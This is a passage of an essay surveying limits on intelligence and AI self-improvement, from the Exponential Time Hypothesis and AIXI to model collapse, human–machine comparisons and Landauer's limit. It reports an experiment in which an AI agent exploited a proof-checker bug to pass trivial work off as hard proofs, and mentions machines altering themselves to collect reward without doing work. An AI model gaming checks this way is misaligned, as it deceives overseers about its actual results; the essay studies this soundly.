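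In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how far such savings could go. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns *3-SAT*, the version of satisfiability with at most three variables in each condition. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant *c* greater than 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in 2 to the power *cn* steps, multiplied by a fixed power of the formula's length. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra variables would roughly double the time. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

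In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the new exponent is *n* multiplied by log log *n* / √(log *n*), apart from a constant. As *n* grows, that fraction shrinks very slowly towards zero, so it eventually falls below any *c*. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

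The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points* puts the threshold for Anthropic's type of algorithm at about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The visible universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down a formula that either algorithm would help with.

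The theoretical effects are larger, although they don't extend to every problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that now have subexponential algorithms, such as finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. It isn't clear that the new method helps for problems where the chosen points must form one connected piece, because a natural way to express connectedness as a formula needs about *n* log *n* variables, which cancels the saving.

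*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes replacing the exponential time hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990, by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. The weaker hypothesis implies that no algorithm can reduce the exponent for 3-SAT from *n* to a smaller power such as *n* to the 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, but it is still an assumption that a better idea could overturn, unlike the halting theorem and the result on large chessboards, which are proved. So when somebody argues that a problem will stop intelligence from rising, it matters a great deal whether the problem's difficulty has been proved.

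### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Most tasks that matter aren't single puzzles, so a limit on intelligence as a whole needs a broader measure. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed one in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a program can simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all these environments.

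The total cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so do the rewards within each environment. Υ is the reward an agent can expect if it is placed in an environment drawn at random according to these weights, without being told which one it is. The agent AIXI is constructed to maximize this expected reward, so no agent can score higher. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

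*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that even an optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Even AIXI cannot score a perfect 1, because success in one environment can rule out success in another. If one environment rewards only agents whose first action is "left", and an equally simple one rewards only those whose first action is "right", every agent fails in at least one of them, however intelligent it is.

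AIXI is also impossible to build. It would have to weigh every program that fits its observations, but because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which of those programs will produce more output and which will run forever without producing any. Hutter expects real agents to get ever closer to AIXI's score without reaching it, as chess programs do with perfect play.

If intelligence has an upper limit, Yampolskiy expects self-improving systems with different starting points to converge on the same design, a practical approximation to AIXI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, however, suggests that an explosion might level off well below the limits of intelligence, in which case there would be no reason for every explosion to end at the same level.

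### Why a maximum score doesn't locate humans

Hutter says that a maximum score, taken at face value, would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he gives reasons not to take it that way. One is that whether there is a maximum can depend on the scale. Suppose chess programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect play, so that their scores can barely rise further. Replacing each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*) gives the same programs, playing the same games, scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 on a scale with no maximum. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but he points out that a tiny advantage in score could still decide which agent survives or gains power.

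The weights in Υ make small differences in score even harder to interpret. Suppose the environments that require difficult engineering have one millionth of the total weight between them. If two agents do equally well elsewhere, one that masters all of these environments scores at most 0.000001 more than one that fails them all. Such a small gap could separate a species that builds computers from one that doesn't. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. A language with a short built-in command for chess would give chess a large weight and raise the score of any agent that plays it well.

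Nobody has calculated a human score. Hutter thinks there is no good argument that humans are near the top. He notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference is not just speed, which makes a further step up plausible. He writes of the possibility that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals: "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." The mathematics of AIXI does not settle the question, because it would be the same whether humans had a thousandth of the maximum score or 99% of it.

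### Speed and intelligence

Hutter also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which computing resources increase very rapidly. Like Chalmers, he argues that a speed explosion can happen without an intelligence explosion.

Hutter's main example is a simulated world full of intelligent agents. If its owners run everything in it 1,000 times faster, the agents make the same decisions as before and notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the owners use the extra computing power to add more agents instead, each one stays as intelligent as it was. The whole society might act more intelligently, as an ant colony does compared with a single ant, but Hutter doubts that this continues without limit.

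The result is different when only the agents speed up. They have more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information. This case is closer to an AI working in the real world, where rivals, diseases and deadlines don't speed up with it.

Speed and intelligence are also hard to separate inside a program. Many search programs find better answers when they have more time, so a faster computer makes their decisions more intelligent. Hutter says that in harder learning problems, most programs eventually stop improving however much computing they get. He considers an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing, even with better algorithms, but he gives little argument for this. If there is a maximum intelligence and minds reach it, they can then differ only in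 speed and in the information they have. If humans were close to that maximum, they could record such minds and follow their thinking in slow motion.

### Yampolskiy's limits on self-improving software

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper lists more than a dozen obstacles to recursive self-improvement. Some concern physics or motivation; for example, a machine might alter itself to collect its reward without doing the work. Obstacles from logic are easier to test because we can check whether a real system meets each theorem's conditions.

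He presents one argument as a formal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. Since the rewriting was part of how it found the solution, the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. This works only if "can solve" includes everything the program might ever become, in the sense that a newborn baby can already do quantum physics. The argument doesn't rule out a program gaining abilities it now lacks.

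Matt Mahoney showed that when a program repeatedly rewrites itself without outside input, its *algorithmic complexity*, the length of its shortest description, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rewrites. For example, we can describe the millionth version by giving the first version and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. Yampolskiy concludes that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice. But a program with a short description can still be extremely capable. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every line of play, although it would take far too long to run. Self-improvement could consist largely of finding faster ways to get such results. Mahoney's result also doesn't cover programs that take in outside data, as real systems do.

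Another obstacle is *Rice's theorem*, by which no single test can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property such as being very intelligent. A system searching blindly through all programs would face this obstacle when it tried to recognise a better one. Yampolskiy accepts that a system can avoid the theorem by testing programs that it designed for a purpose. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related result, that no test can accept every real improvement and nothing else if the candidates can depend on the test itself. A candidate could run the test on its own code, then do badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. The obstacle disappears if the list of candidates is limited and each test has a time limit. Engineers already work this way, and accept that they will sometimes reject a good design.

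Yampolskiy also cites the *No Free Lunch* theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He argues that a search for better minds therefore has nothing to guide it. But this average gives equal weight to problems with no pattern. Designers of minds start with a great deal of information, including evidence from brains and AI systems that already work.

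*Löb's theorem* would matter more to a system that requires proof. A consistent mathematical system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. A machine that must prove that everything its successor proves is true before building it may therefore be unable to approve a successor as powerful as itself. This is a difficulty for the *Gödel machine*, a design that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. It doesn't affect a machine that relies on experiments. In a longer paper from the same year, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy reports that Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson consider experiment the only practical approach.

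He also argues that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving none for the result. That would prevent it from predicting all its thoughts in advance. But it doesn't need to predict them to improve its code. It can read the code one part at a time and run a modified copy on another computer. Yampolskiy fears that minds become harder to understand faster than they become better at understanding. He may be right, but no theorem shows this.

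Two of his obstacles would probably matter in practice. The first is that errors accumulate. If each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody detects, the chance of at least one after 100 generations is 63%. Testing and being able to return to an older version would reduce the danger but would take time. The second is that a system has to recognise improvement at levels above its own. This is easy in chess, where the new version can play the old one, but it is much harder to tell which of two systems has better judgement about what research to pursue.

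The longer paper gives an example of a process that improves itself and then stops. A compiler, a program that translates and optimises other programs, can optimise its own code. Yampolskiy suggests it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon reach a point where another pass changes nothing. It stops improving because it has a fixed set of techniques and has used them all. Further improvement would require new techniques, and the example is no reason to think an AI researcher couldn't invent them.

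### Self-modification and computability

Yampolskiy also cites Jiří Wiedermann, who argued that future machines will solve the same problems humans can solve, but much faster and more reliably. Selmer Bringsjord raised a similar objection to Chalmers, about classes of computer. Chien-Ping Lu proved a precise result of this type in *The Computational Boundary of Inference* (2026).

Lu considers a system that can change any part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. As long as a program can carry out each change, one ordinary program can simulate the system's whole history by running the system, making each change when the system would, and continuing with the new version. So anything the system can eventually compute could also be computed by an ordinary program with the same outside information. Self-modification therefore cannot enable the system to solve the halting problem.

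The theorem applies to systems that always finish and give exact answers. It treats people, sensors and truly random numbers as outside resources that must be counted, and it ignores time and memory. Lu gives the example of a system that solves problems slowly and stores each answer, so it can answer more and more questions instantly. Its ability grows without end while it stays in the same class. Lu states that the theorem puts no quantitative limit on practical improvement.

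A computer can go beyond the class in one way, but it is of little use. To answer the halting problem, it can guess that every program runs forever, run each one, and change the guess if the program stops. Each guess will eventually be right and stay right, but while a program is still running, nobody can know whether the current guess is final. Lu's paper shows that the problems solvable in this way are exactly those a computer could solve with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question.

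Revising a program also doesn't guarantee that it will get better. Lu tested a small learning program that could rewrite its rule for choosing questions. After the task changed, the program recovered enough to cover about 50% of the possible questions, while a simple fixed method covered 53% with far fewer samples.

### Training on a system's own output

Many AI systems learn to imitate examples, so such a system might try to improve itself by training its successor on examples it has written. Hector Zenil (2026) originally argued in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that this process must degenerate as the share of outside data falls towards zero, but a revised version of the paper corrects this claim.

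Let *P* be the true distribution of the data and *Q* the model's version of it. In each generation *t*, the next model combines a share α of *P* with a share 1 − α of the current *Q*, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If α is always zero, the error never shrinks. If α falls over time, whether the error approaches zero depends on whether the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, data from *P* becomes a negligible part of each generation's training, but the error still falls towards zero, with only 1% left after 99 generations. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

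This calculation assumes that each model reproduces its training mixture perfectly. Real models learn from a finite number of examples and can lose rare ones by chance. Zenil calculates that, in a simple model where each generation trains only on *N* random examples from the last, the expected diversity falls by a fraction 1/*N* each time. It halves in about 690 generations with 1,000 examples, and in about seven with ten. To prevent this, the number of examples has to grow fast enough as the share of outside data falls. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such a loss would occur even in a system that understood itself perfectly.

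Zenil's result applies to models whose only aim is to imitate. The best imitation of the current model is an identical copy, so imitation alone gives no direction for improvement. A chess program that plays against itself is different because the rules determine who wins, regardless of how the program evaluates its positions. Similarly, a proof checker can reject an invalid proof, and a clock can show whether new code is faster. With such checks, a system could improve even if it generated all its own training examples. Computation cannot create new information about the outside world, but it can make existing information usable, as when a computer factors a large number.

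As we would expect if this is right, a survey of 1,250 papers found that training on self-generated data works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse results where it cannot (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*). Chen, Wang and Qu also point out that none of the impossibility results limits what self-improvement could achieve combined with human direction.

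Zenil thinks the harder case is a system that must improve its own standards of success. In one experiment in the survey, an AI system retrained a model with 30 billion parameters over several weeks without human help. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were rising while its results on an outside test were not, and it began to count suspiciously high internal scores against a candidate. It finished eighth of about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. The system corrected one of its own standards, but it could do so only because people had supplied another for comparison.

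## How far human and machine performance suggests minds can exceed ours

No theorem shows where humans fall on the scale of possible minds, so any estimate of how far we are from the top has to come from comparing minds that exist. We can compare people with one another, humans with other apes, and the best humans with machines, which now outperform them at some tasks.

### The village idiot and Einstein

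In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they tend to put the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He placed the two at almost the same point on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and the machines people might build, because all humans have nearly the same brain. His scale left much room above Einstein.

If the picture is right, minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein, and a steadily improving AI would cross the whole human range very quickly. But nobody measured the distances in the picture. The room for intelligence beyond Einstein's is an assumption, and whether the human range is narrow depends on whether similar brains must be close in ability.

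Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that a machine that reaches the level of a severely impaired human need not soon reach that of a typical one, even though the two humans' brains are similar. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which reach several hundred miles an hour while others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. Someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour has much more left to do, because they don't yet have the design of a fast car. An AI that performs like a severely impaired human may be like the home-made car. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines that passed the level of the dead did not quickly surpass the living.

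Evolution could also produce a wide range of human ability even if improving on the human design were extremely hard. If most of the variation comes from harmful mutations, its size depends on how fast new mutations appear and how strongly natural selection removes them.

Grace's objection defeats the argument that AI must cross the human range quickly because human brains are alike. It doesn't limit how far AI could exceed humans, and she told a commenter she thinks AI far beyond human abilities is likely. On her account of mutations, if everyone carries some harmful ones, a brain of the ordinary human design without them would presumably do better than even Einstein's.

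### What human evolution suggests about better brains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a mind gains by using its ability to build a better mind. He sketches a pessimistic answer, in which equal gains in performance take exponentially more computing. Engineers might then build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of such machines would achieve only logarithmically more than one and would not be worth the cost of making them.

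He thinks human evolution counts against the idea that each advance is exponentially harder than the last. If it were, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On rough fossil dates, the earlier step took a little over two million years and the later one a little under. Humans then developed farming, science and computers even though, unlike an AI, they couldn't enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

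Yudkowsky also draws two conclusions from comparing human and chimpanzee brains, as Kaj Sotala (2016) reports in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* The first is that large cognitive gains do not always need exponentially more hardware, since the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The second is that the brain's organisation must have improved as well as its size. Natural selection can change brain size quickly, so human intelligence would have evolved much faster if a bigger brain had been enough.

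The conclusion about hardware depends on how we measure the gain in ability. A fourfold increase in brain size is two doublings. If humans are two equal steps in ability above chimpanzees, the record fits the pessimistic rule that each step takes one doubling. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the difference is much larger. It looks much larger, since only humans build computers, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

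Time is also a poor measure of how difficult a trait was to evolve, because population sizes and the strength of selection change. Skulls show how big a brain was but very little about how well it worked. Yudkowsky calls the short version of his argument "incredibly oversimplified" and offers a longer analysis that reaches roughly the same conclusion.

All this evidence also comes from the one lineage that produced us, so, as with Chalmers's argument from evolution, we would see a success even if improvement usually stalls at the level of an ape. The record is fairly good evidence that returns to better brains had not collapsed before the human level, but it ends there and cannot show what happens beyond it.

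Sotala gives a reason to expect the returns to intelligence to continue beyond the human level. Human brains seem to be limited by the width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons use, the speed of their signals, the growing share of a larger brain taken up by wiring, and the unreliability of the tiny channels that produce the signals. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at the same level where biology limits us.

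### What expertise suggests about AI

Sotala's study is a response to an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. The further ahead we try to predict, the more possibilities there are to consider, and the more small errors in our models and measurements grow. Past some point, more computing power no longer helps. Since good decisions depend on predictions, Lawrence concluded that intelligence has a limit. Sotala accepts this but uses research on experts to examine whether humans are anywhere near that limit.

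Experts rarely work through every possibility. In the psychologist Gary Klein's model, a firefighter recognises a fire as a familiar type and immediately knows which goals make sense, what to watch and what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, the firefighter runs a mental simulation, for example by imagining where to attach a rescue harness and whether it would injure the wearer. Pattern recognition and mental simulation both depend on *mental representations*, patterns learned from experience that pick out what matters. Sotala assumes that AI will also rely on these two abilities, since machine learning works by finding useful patterns in data.

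People acquire such patterns only if they find out whether they were right. In a 1992 survey, James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians among the professions whose experts perform well, and court judges, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers among those whose experts perform poorly. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns the answer, while an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never learn it.

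#### Mental simulation

According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually contain about three causal factors and six steps. One professor predicted Poland's change to a market economy fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. His main error was about unemployment, which rose more slowly than he expected because the government took longer than it had promised to close unproductive factories. A program could add the government's caution as a fourth factor, along with thousands of others, and run the simulation again.

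Sotala's best evidence that better simulation improves prediction comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best volunteers, whom Tetlock called *superforecasters*, predicted world events more accurately than intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away. Many spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. A moderate improvement in method had roughly tripled how far ahead they could forecast with similar accuracy.

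Superforecasters sometimes broke a question into smaller ones. One of them, Bill Flack, was asked whether tests would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, then listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian enemies and contamination after death. Sotala suggests that an AI could research each branch in a separate process and combine the results in a main process. Human teams already gain accuracy by sharing work, although each member has to read much of the same material.

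More computer memory would not automatically make such simulations possible. Sotala notes that adding memory chips to a computer running a simulated brain would not give that brain a larger working memory. Working memory may depend on how well the brain separates relevant from irrelevant information, and enlarging it would require, in part, better software.

#### Pattern recognition and learning

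Machines can find patterns that no human would think to look for. By 2015, programs could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. Sotala concludes that a subject's predictability depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory, and human behaviour may likewise turn out to be more predictable than it now seems.

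An AI might also learn more from each example. Some people learn more from each example than others, and the benefits of greater ability show no sign of levelling off within the human range. An American study followed children who scored in the top 1% on ability tests. As adults, 3.8% of the lowest quarter of this group held patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter and 19% of a group selected from the top 1 in 10,000. Ambition and good schools may explain some of the difference, but patent rates should have levelled off if extra ability stopped mattering near the top.

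Some critics argue that knowledge requires slow interaction with the world. Sotala points out that chess players improve mostly by studying old games, guessing each move and checking it against the grandmaster's. An AI could learn about people the same way from the many conversations recorded online. He accepts that physics would probably need new experiments.

#### Where the limits of prediction apply

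In some subjects neither ability helps much. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein explain why by noting that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have forecast that.

Sotala therefore rules out a machine that plans for every contingency decades in advance. But a strong chess player can't plan a whole game at the first move either, and still beats a novice by responding better at each turn. It may be impossible to predict a rare event like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but a good forecaster can predict much of what governments will do afterwards.

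Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction put no meaningful upper bound on AI in practice, and that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks. He gives several good reasons to think humans are below the limit, but doesn't show how far below. The claim about days or weeks is much weaker, because it relies on his having found no minimum time for the process, which is not evidence that the process would be fast.

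### Measured gaps in chess, physics and forecasting

The best chess programs are far stronger than any human. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human Elo rating, 2882, in 2014, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on lists for chess programs. A difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gap of a little over 700 points means odds of about 60 to 1. At his peak, Carlsen could expect about three draws and 97 losses in 100 games against such a program. This figure is approximate because the programs earn their ratings by playing one another rather than people.

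Carlsen's lead over a strong club player is about as large as the machines' lead. A beginner might play at around 800, roughly 2,000 points below Carlsen, so on this scale the human range is nearly three times as wide as the machines' lead. That doesn't seem to fit Yudkowsky's picture, in which the human range is tiny. However, Elo measures the odds of winning, and it compresses differences near perfect play because strong players draw so often. If a program draws 90 games out of 100 against a perfect player and loses the other ten, the perfect player is only 35 points ahead.

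In theoretical physics, machines have come close to a perfect score on the available test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without web access it got 46. The researchers initially marked several more answers wrong, but after consulting the specialists they found that the errors were in the specialists' own solutions.

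No human took the whole test, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. GPT-6 Astra therefore has far greater breadth than any individual. Its depth is harder to judge, because it scored 98% and we can't tell from that how much harder the problems could get before it failed. Solving them also involves applying known techniques to new cases. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists still have to choose the theory, the question and the calculation, and that in their experience AI agents are poor at swapping an intractable problem for an easier one that is just as interesting.

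In forecasting, the best machines are about level with the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
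|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that either team is better. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Four individual professionals still beat every bot.

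Another test gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment objects that this compares improving machines with a human record that stopped two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, in which people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

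### Why the gap depends on the task

Machines outperform humans by the most in subjects such as chess and formal mathematics, where a program can check their answers quickly. By contrast, someone who forecasts an election six months away has to wait that long for a single result, and nobody can rerun the election to see how else it might have gone.

Automatic checks also work on answers that no human knows. That makes unsolved mathematical problems a better test of superhuman ability than any exam with a human answer key, because every human attempt at them has failed. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which carried a million-dollar prize. These solutions are direct evidence that machines can do mathematics that the best humans tried and failed to do. They don't show how large the gap is, since nobody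 knows how much longer people would have needed.

Much of science falls between mathematics and forecasting. An exam can check a physicist's final number, but *PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI in theoretical physics, warns that a correct number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. Experts have to check arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose. For First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), a test with just ten unpublished mathematics problems, the organisers planned to use about 30 referees. As machines improve, it will get harder to find referees who can judge their work.

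Chance limits the gap in a different way. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a 70% probability. Forecasters are often graded by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while a weaker one who says 60% scores 0.22. Without new information, no amount of intelligence can get the average below 0.21. It would also take over 300 such questions to clearly distinguish the difference between the two forecasters from luck.

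Real differences are also small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites scores from 2024 of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. It estimates that a forecaster could beat a well-calibrated prediction market, whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, by only about 0.01 to 0.03. That is a reasonable estimate for forecasters who have roughly the same information as the market, but a mind that found overlooked evidence could do better, and one that knew every outcome would score zero.

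Large betting winnings are weak evidence of a mind that exceeds ours. The writer Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he met the founder of a company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Among thousands of people placing bets, a few will do extremely well by luck, and they are the ones most likely to talk about it.

The forecasting results also test part of Sotala's argument. Cassi's system works much as he suggested, by generating sub-questions, searching for evidence on each one and combining several models' forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political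 questions.

This enormous advantage in research has so far brought machines only roughly level with the best human forecasters. The best people may already forecast almost as well as chance allows, or the machines' extra research may only make up for their weaknesses. De Neufville favours something like the second explanation. He notes that AI forecasters cannot read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections, and concludes that they are not close to their ceiling. If he is right, machines should pull ahead as their makers fix these faults. If they stay level with the top humans for years while improving at everything else, chance would be the better explanation.

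### Many copies of a human-level system

A large number of machines working together might achieve far more than any group of people, even if no single machine became much cleverer than a person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines this possibility. It defines *AGI* as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as *ASI*, or artificial superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem with the technology of 2010, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

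The main advantage of AI systems over humans is that they can be copied. It takes about two decades to raise and educate a scientist, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy an AI system, including everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute is growing tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, someone who can run one copy today could run ten billion, more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence.

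Groups of AI systems could also organise themselves in ways that people cannot. Human organisations have many layers of management because one person can only talk to so many others. An AI in charge of a company might communicate directly with every worker. Copies of an AI can quickly share what they learn. A group can also train one copy as a specialist, duplicate it as often as the work requires and shut the duplicates down afterwards.

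How much this would help is uncertain. Copies can work in parallel, but they may share blind spots, an objection the commenter raised to Kirk-Giannini. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far identical systems can match the varied skills of a human team. Suppose 101 advisers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if they are copies that all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

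Adding weaker members can also make a group worse. In the summer 2026 Metaculus contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26.

Copies of an AI system are much more useful when something can check their work. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, then 5,000 copies have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out. Without a checker, the correct proof would be lost among thousands of wrong ones. Large groups of AI systems should therefore exceed human performance most easily where results can be checked, which is also where single systems already do.

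Genewein and colleagues also discuss the *abstraction barrier*, the hypothesis that systems trained on human ideas can recombine those ideas but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a present-day model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could work out general relativity. Such a barrier might keep each system near the human level, though they suggest that large groups of systems could still go well beyond that level. This is plausible for problems that existing ideas can solve, but if a problem needs a new idea, adding more systems would help only if at least one of them could form it.

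They regard a plateau near the human level as unlikely, at least for groups. But their standard for superintelligence measures what a whole system achieves, so a billion human-level minds could meet it even if none were cleverer than a person. Such a system would show that human institutions are far from the limit of what minds can do together, but not how intelligent a single mind can become.

Large groups are also good at finding faults in whatever checks their work. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the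 cheating.

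## How much computation physics allows

Running billions of copies of an AI system, or one system billions of times larger, would take enormous computing power. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy and matter can support. These limits apply to every mind, whoever designs it, but they are far above what today's computers achieve.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. A bit has two possible states, 0 and 1. To erase it, a computer puts it into one state, say 0, whatever it was before. The number of possible states falls from two to one, which lowers the bit's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature *T* raises their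 entropy by *Q*/*T*, so the heat must satisfy

*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, *kT* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvin it is a hundred times lower than at room temperature. But cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings takes at least as much energy as it saves, so the lower limit saves energy overall only in places that are already cold, such as deep space.

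Modern computers use about a billion times more energy than Landauer's limit, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025). Much of the excess comes from moving information. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists the energy needed to send one bit off a chip as 1 to 10 trillionths of a joule, which is between 350 million and 3.5 billion times the limit. Memory circuits add to the excess, largely through the heat from discharging the capacitors that hold the bits, according to *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026).

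### The room left in present chip designs

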